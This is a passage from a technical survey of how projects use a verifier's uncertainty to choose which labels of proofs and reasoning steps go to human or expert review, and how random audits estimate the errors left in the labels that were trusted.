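The researchers then had people audit the unanimous labels in slices. The proofs in each slice came from the same problem source and were written by the same model using the same method. The model either wrote its own proof, reworded a reference proof or filled in missing steps. People checked about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of a slice in three cumulative rounds, and their verdicts had to match the unanimous labels at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded the whole slice.

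Of 30 slices, 18 passed. Agreement with people averaged 94.3% in those 18 and about 72% in the 12 that failed. Counting all 30 slices equally, roughly one unanimous label in seven was wrong. No entropy threshold could have separated the passing slices from the failing ones, because every label had the same vote entropy. The next table shows one slice that passed and three that failed.

| Slice | "Correct" labels that people confirmed | "Incorrect" labels that people confirmed | Result |
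|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench problems, GPT-5-mini's own proofs | 10 of 10 | 17 of 17 | Passed |
| USAMO problems, proofs reworded by GPT-5-mini | 14 of 14 | 4 of 13 | Failed |
| Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's own proofs | 13 of 19 | 2 of 5 | Failed |
| OlympiadBench problems, steps filled in by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 14 | Failed |

In the second row, all the "correct" labels were right but most of the "incorrect" ones were wrong, so discarding the whole slice also threw away good labels. Auditing the "correct" and "incorrect" labels separately could have saved them, but would have required more checking.

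The audits were small, so a slice that just passes, with 27 matches out of 30, could have a true agreement rate as low as 79%, according to the researchers' calculation at 90% confidence. They consider this acceptable for training data. The 94.3% agreement rate is also biased slightly upward, because the researchers calculated it from the same checks they used to select the slices. Even at that rate, about 860 of the 15,076 proofs labelled this way would have wrong labels.

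Yang and colleagues spent under 100 hours on the audit and estimate that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200. Their estimate covers all 20,904 training examples, but only 15,076 needed this procedure. The rest were official solutions, graded student work or deliberately worthless proofs. Labelling the 15,076 by hand would have taken about 1,570 hours at the rate measured in a related task (90 hours for 864 proofs), or about 750 at the researchers' more cautious rate of 50 hours per thousand, so the saving is large either way.

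### ActPRM sends uncertain solutions to a stronger model

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, label steps, stopping at the first faulty one. Their process reward model, ActPRM, has several output heads that each score every step. It counts a solution as uncertain if either of two things happens at any step up to the first one it considers faulty:

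- the average score gives the more likely verdict a probability below 0.95
- the heads' scores have a standard deviation above 0.005

The first condition is an entropy threshold of 0.29 bits. The second catches steps where the average is confident but the heads differ slightly. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone.

A stronger model, QwQ-32B, labels the uncertain solutions, and ActPRM trains on those labels. ActPRM discards the confident solutions without labelling them, whereas the entropy rule would accept the verifier's own labels for them. Discarding them keeps confident mistakes out of the training data but also leaves those mistakes uncorrected.

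In a test with 100,000 solutions, labelling half of them gave the same F1 on ProcessBench (0.673) as labelling all. Duan and colleagues then applied the rule to 1,061,763 solutions. It selected 563,030 for labelling, or 53%, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 60%. Training on the selected solutions raised F1 to 0.750, compared with 0.735 for an earlier PRM of the same size whose labels took far more resources to produce. QwQ-32B itself scores 0.816, so its labels contain mistakes too.

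The saving is limited partly because one uncertain step sends a whole solution for labelling. If each step had a 10% chance of being uncertain, independently of the others, a seven-step solution would be sent 52% of the time. Sending only the uncertain steps for review could save more, although the reviewer would still have to read the steps before them.

### AdvancedMathBench and OPV send uncertain cases to experts

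*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of repeated verdicts to build a benchmark of university-level proofs. A verifier judges each proof several times. The researchers drop problems whose proofs it consistently accepts, along with individual proofs that are trivial to judge. Experts with doctoral-level training then review the plausible proofs on which the verdicts vary, label each proof as valid or invalid, and mark the faulty steps. This produced 888 labelled proofs.

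Here low entropy is a reason to leave a case out, since a benchmark of easy cases would not distinguish between good verifiers. But uncertain proofs are more often invalid than proofs in general. When Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on additional proofs chosen this way, it became better at catching invalid proofs but worse at accepting valid ones. They corrected this by having models use the experts' suggestions to repair about 1,200 faulty proofs, then adding the repaired versions to the training data. Other models, not people, checked the repairs.

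| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional proofs | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With the additional proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight of eight checks pass | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The test had only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) selects solutions for expert review by running its verifier several times on each one. Each check identifies the first faulty step or finds none, and the consistency is the share of checks that give the most common answer. If four checks blame step 3 and four blame step 4, the consistency is only 0.5, although all eight agree that the solution is faulty. An entropy over the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" would be 0 and miss the disagreement about which step is at fault. Experts reviewed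 solutions with a consistency below 0.25 in the first round and below 0.5 in the second.

The following table compares what the five projects do with each kind of case.

| Project | What it labels | Confident cases | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Whole proofs | Train on the label | Discard or send to experts |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole proofs | Train on the label if the slice passes an audit | Discard |
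| Duan and colleagues | Steps, up to the first error | Leave out | Send to a stronger model |
| Kong and colleagues | Whole proofs, with faulty steps marked | Leave out | Send to experts |
| Wu and colleagues | The first faulty step | Send a random sample to experts | Send to experts |

### Choosing which uncertain cases experts label

There may be too few experts to label even the uncertain cases. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) argues that experts should label cases where the judge lacks information, rather than cases where experts disagree. His method estimates how a group of people would split on an item by counting the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels and adding any real labels.

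Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two labels for each of two items, and each prediction counts as five labels. The first item has no human labels, while the second has ten, split five and five. Both have a total entropy of 1 bit. The epistemic part is 0.13 bits for the first item and 0.05 bits for the second, because the ten labels are already good evidence that people disagree about the second item. This epistemic part depends on the evidence collected so far, whereas the epistemic part in CoT Entropy measures disagreement between critiques.

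Lail tested the idea on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, predicted how the human labels would split, and the method started with zero to ten human labels per pair. Each rule then chose 311 pairs, a tenth of the total, for more human labels. The table shows how much the extra labels reduced the total error in the estimated splits for the chosen pairs.

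| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Highest entropy after adding the existing labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by the entropy of the judge's prediction, which did no better than random choice. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well as the epistemic ranking. The judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail's preplanned comparison used a different version of the epistemic ranking, which removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

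The method could have almost no benefit for a new batch of reasoning steps. None of the steps has a human label, so they differ only in how reliable the verifier is on each one. If it is about equally reliable on all of them, the two rankings nearly agree, as Lail's analysis predicts. People also disagree less often about whether a step in a proof is valid than about what a sentence implies. The method is more useful to a project that already has labels for some steps, or that can tell which kinds of problem are unfamiliar to its verifier.

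### Discarding uncertain cases makes a dataset easier

A dataset of only confident labels has fewer hard cases than the material it came from. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 labels, discarding the half above the median entropy raises the verifier's measured accuracy on the rest from 78% to 87%, although the verifier has not improved.

The missing cases can also be the most useful ones for training. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B to label 256,000 solutions from their uncertain group and the same number drawn at random from all the solutions. The PRM trained on the uncertain solutions did consistently better on ProcessBench than the one trained on the random set, even though its training loss was higher, which suggests the uncertain examples were harder to learn.

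Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions with two methods and discarded the 40% on which the methods disagreed. This removed many wrong labels, but it probably also removed many solutions whose errors are hard to see.

A verifier can still learn when contested cases are discarded from its training data. Yang and colleagues trained only on unanimous cases but kept contested proofs in their test set, and people labelled the whole test set. Their largest verifier reached 82.4% accuracy on it, up from 72.5% for the model they started from. Their smallest verifier also improved, but still caught only about 57% of the invalid proofs. These results would probably have looked better if the test set had left out the contested proofs.

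### Random audits of trusted labels

Reviewing only uncertain labels does not reveal how many of the trusted ones are wrong. In the worked example, 22% of all labels are wrong. Reviewers check the half with the highest entropy, 500 labels, and find 154 mistakes. They would estimate an overall error rate of 31% if they assumed the trusted half was equally error-prone, or 15% if they assumed it had no mistakes.

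*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem verification bias and gives the limits of what such a review can establish. The reviewers have confirmed that 346 labels are right but know nothing about the 500 they did not review, so the verifier's accuracy could be between 34.6% and 84.6%.

A random sample of the trusted labels narrows this range. Suppose a person checks 100 of them and finds 13 mistakes. Each half makes up 50% of the labels, so the estimated error rate is

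0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 30.8% = 21.9%

The estimate does not require calibrated scores, because it uses entropy only to divide the labels into groups. Labels must be sampled at random from each group, and the estimate must weight each group in proportion to its size.

Choi and colleagues tested this kind of audit on GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the confidence it reported. With 200 human labels spread over the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups, which received too few labels. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only a little.

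An audit can also mislead if its sample has a different mix of accepted and rejected items from the whole dataset. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), International Mathematical Olympiad medallists judged whether 50 automatically graded proofs solved their problems, without seeing the grades. They agreed with the automatic judge on 48 (96%). They accepted all 36 proofs that the judge had accepted and 2 of the 14 it had rejected. If the judge had rejected four fifths of all the proofs, the same rates would give an overall agreement of 89%.

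Checking only the solutions that a verifier flags does not measure how many faulty ones it misses. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier eight times on each of 674,000 solutions in a public dataset and flagged the 53,700 in which it reported an error in at least six runs. Experts checked 50 of the flagged solutions and found that 44 were faulty, so the researchers estimated that at least 7.0% of the dataset is faulty. The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out faulty solutions that the verifier did not flag, and estimating their number would require checking a sample of the unflagged solutions.

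The same researchers did include such checks when they collected training labels. They spent 80% of the experts' effort on uncertain solutions and 20% on randomly chosen solutions where the verifier was consistent, so that the experts could correct its confident errors. Finding each mistake in the second group takes more effort because most of its labels are right, but an entropy threshold would let those mistakes through.

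Having another model do the audit may not save much human work, because people first have to measure how often that model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers and 83% of all answers, the estimated share of right answers is (0.83 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 78%. When the first two rates are close, small errors in measuring them have a large effect on the estimate.

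Choi and colleagues tried this with eight models that judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit of the same precision, and none did on a second benchmark that used images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.
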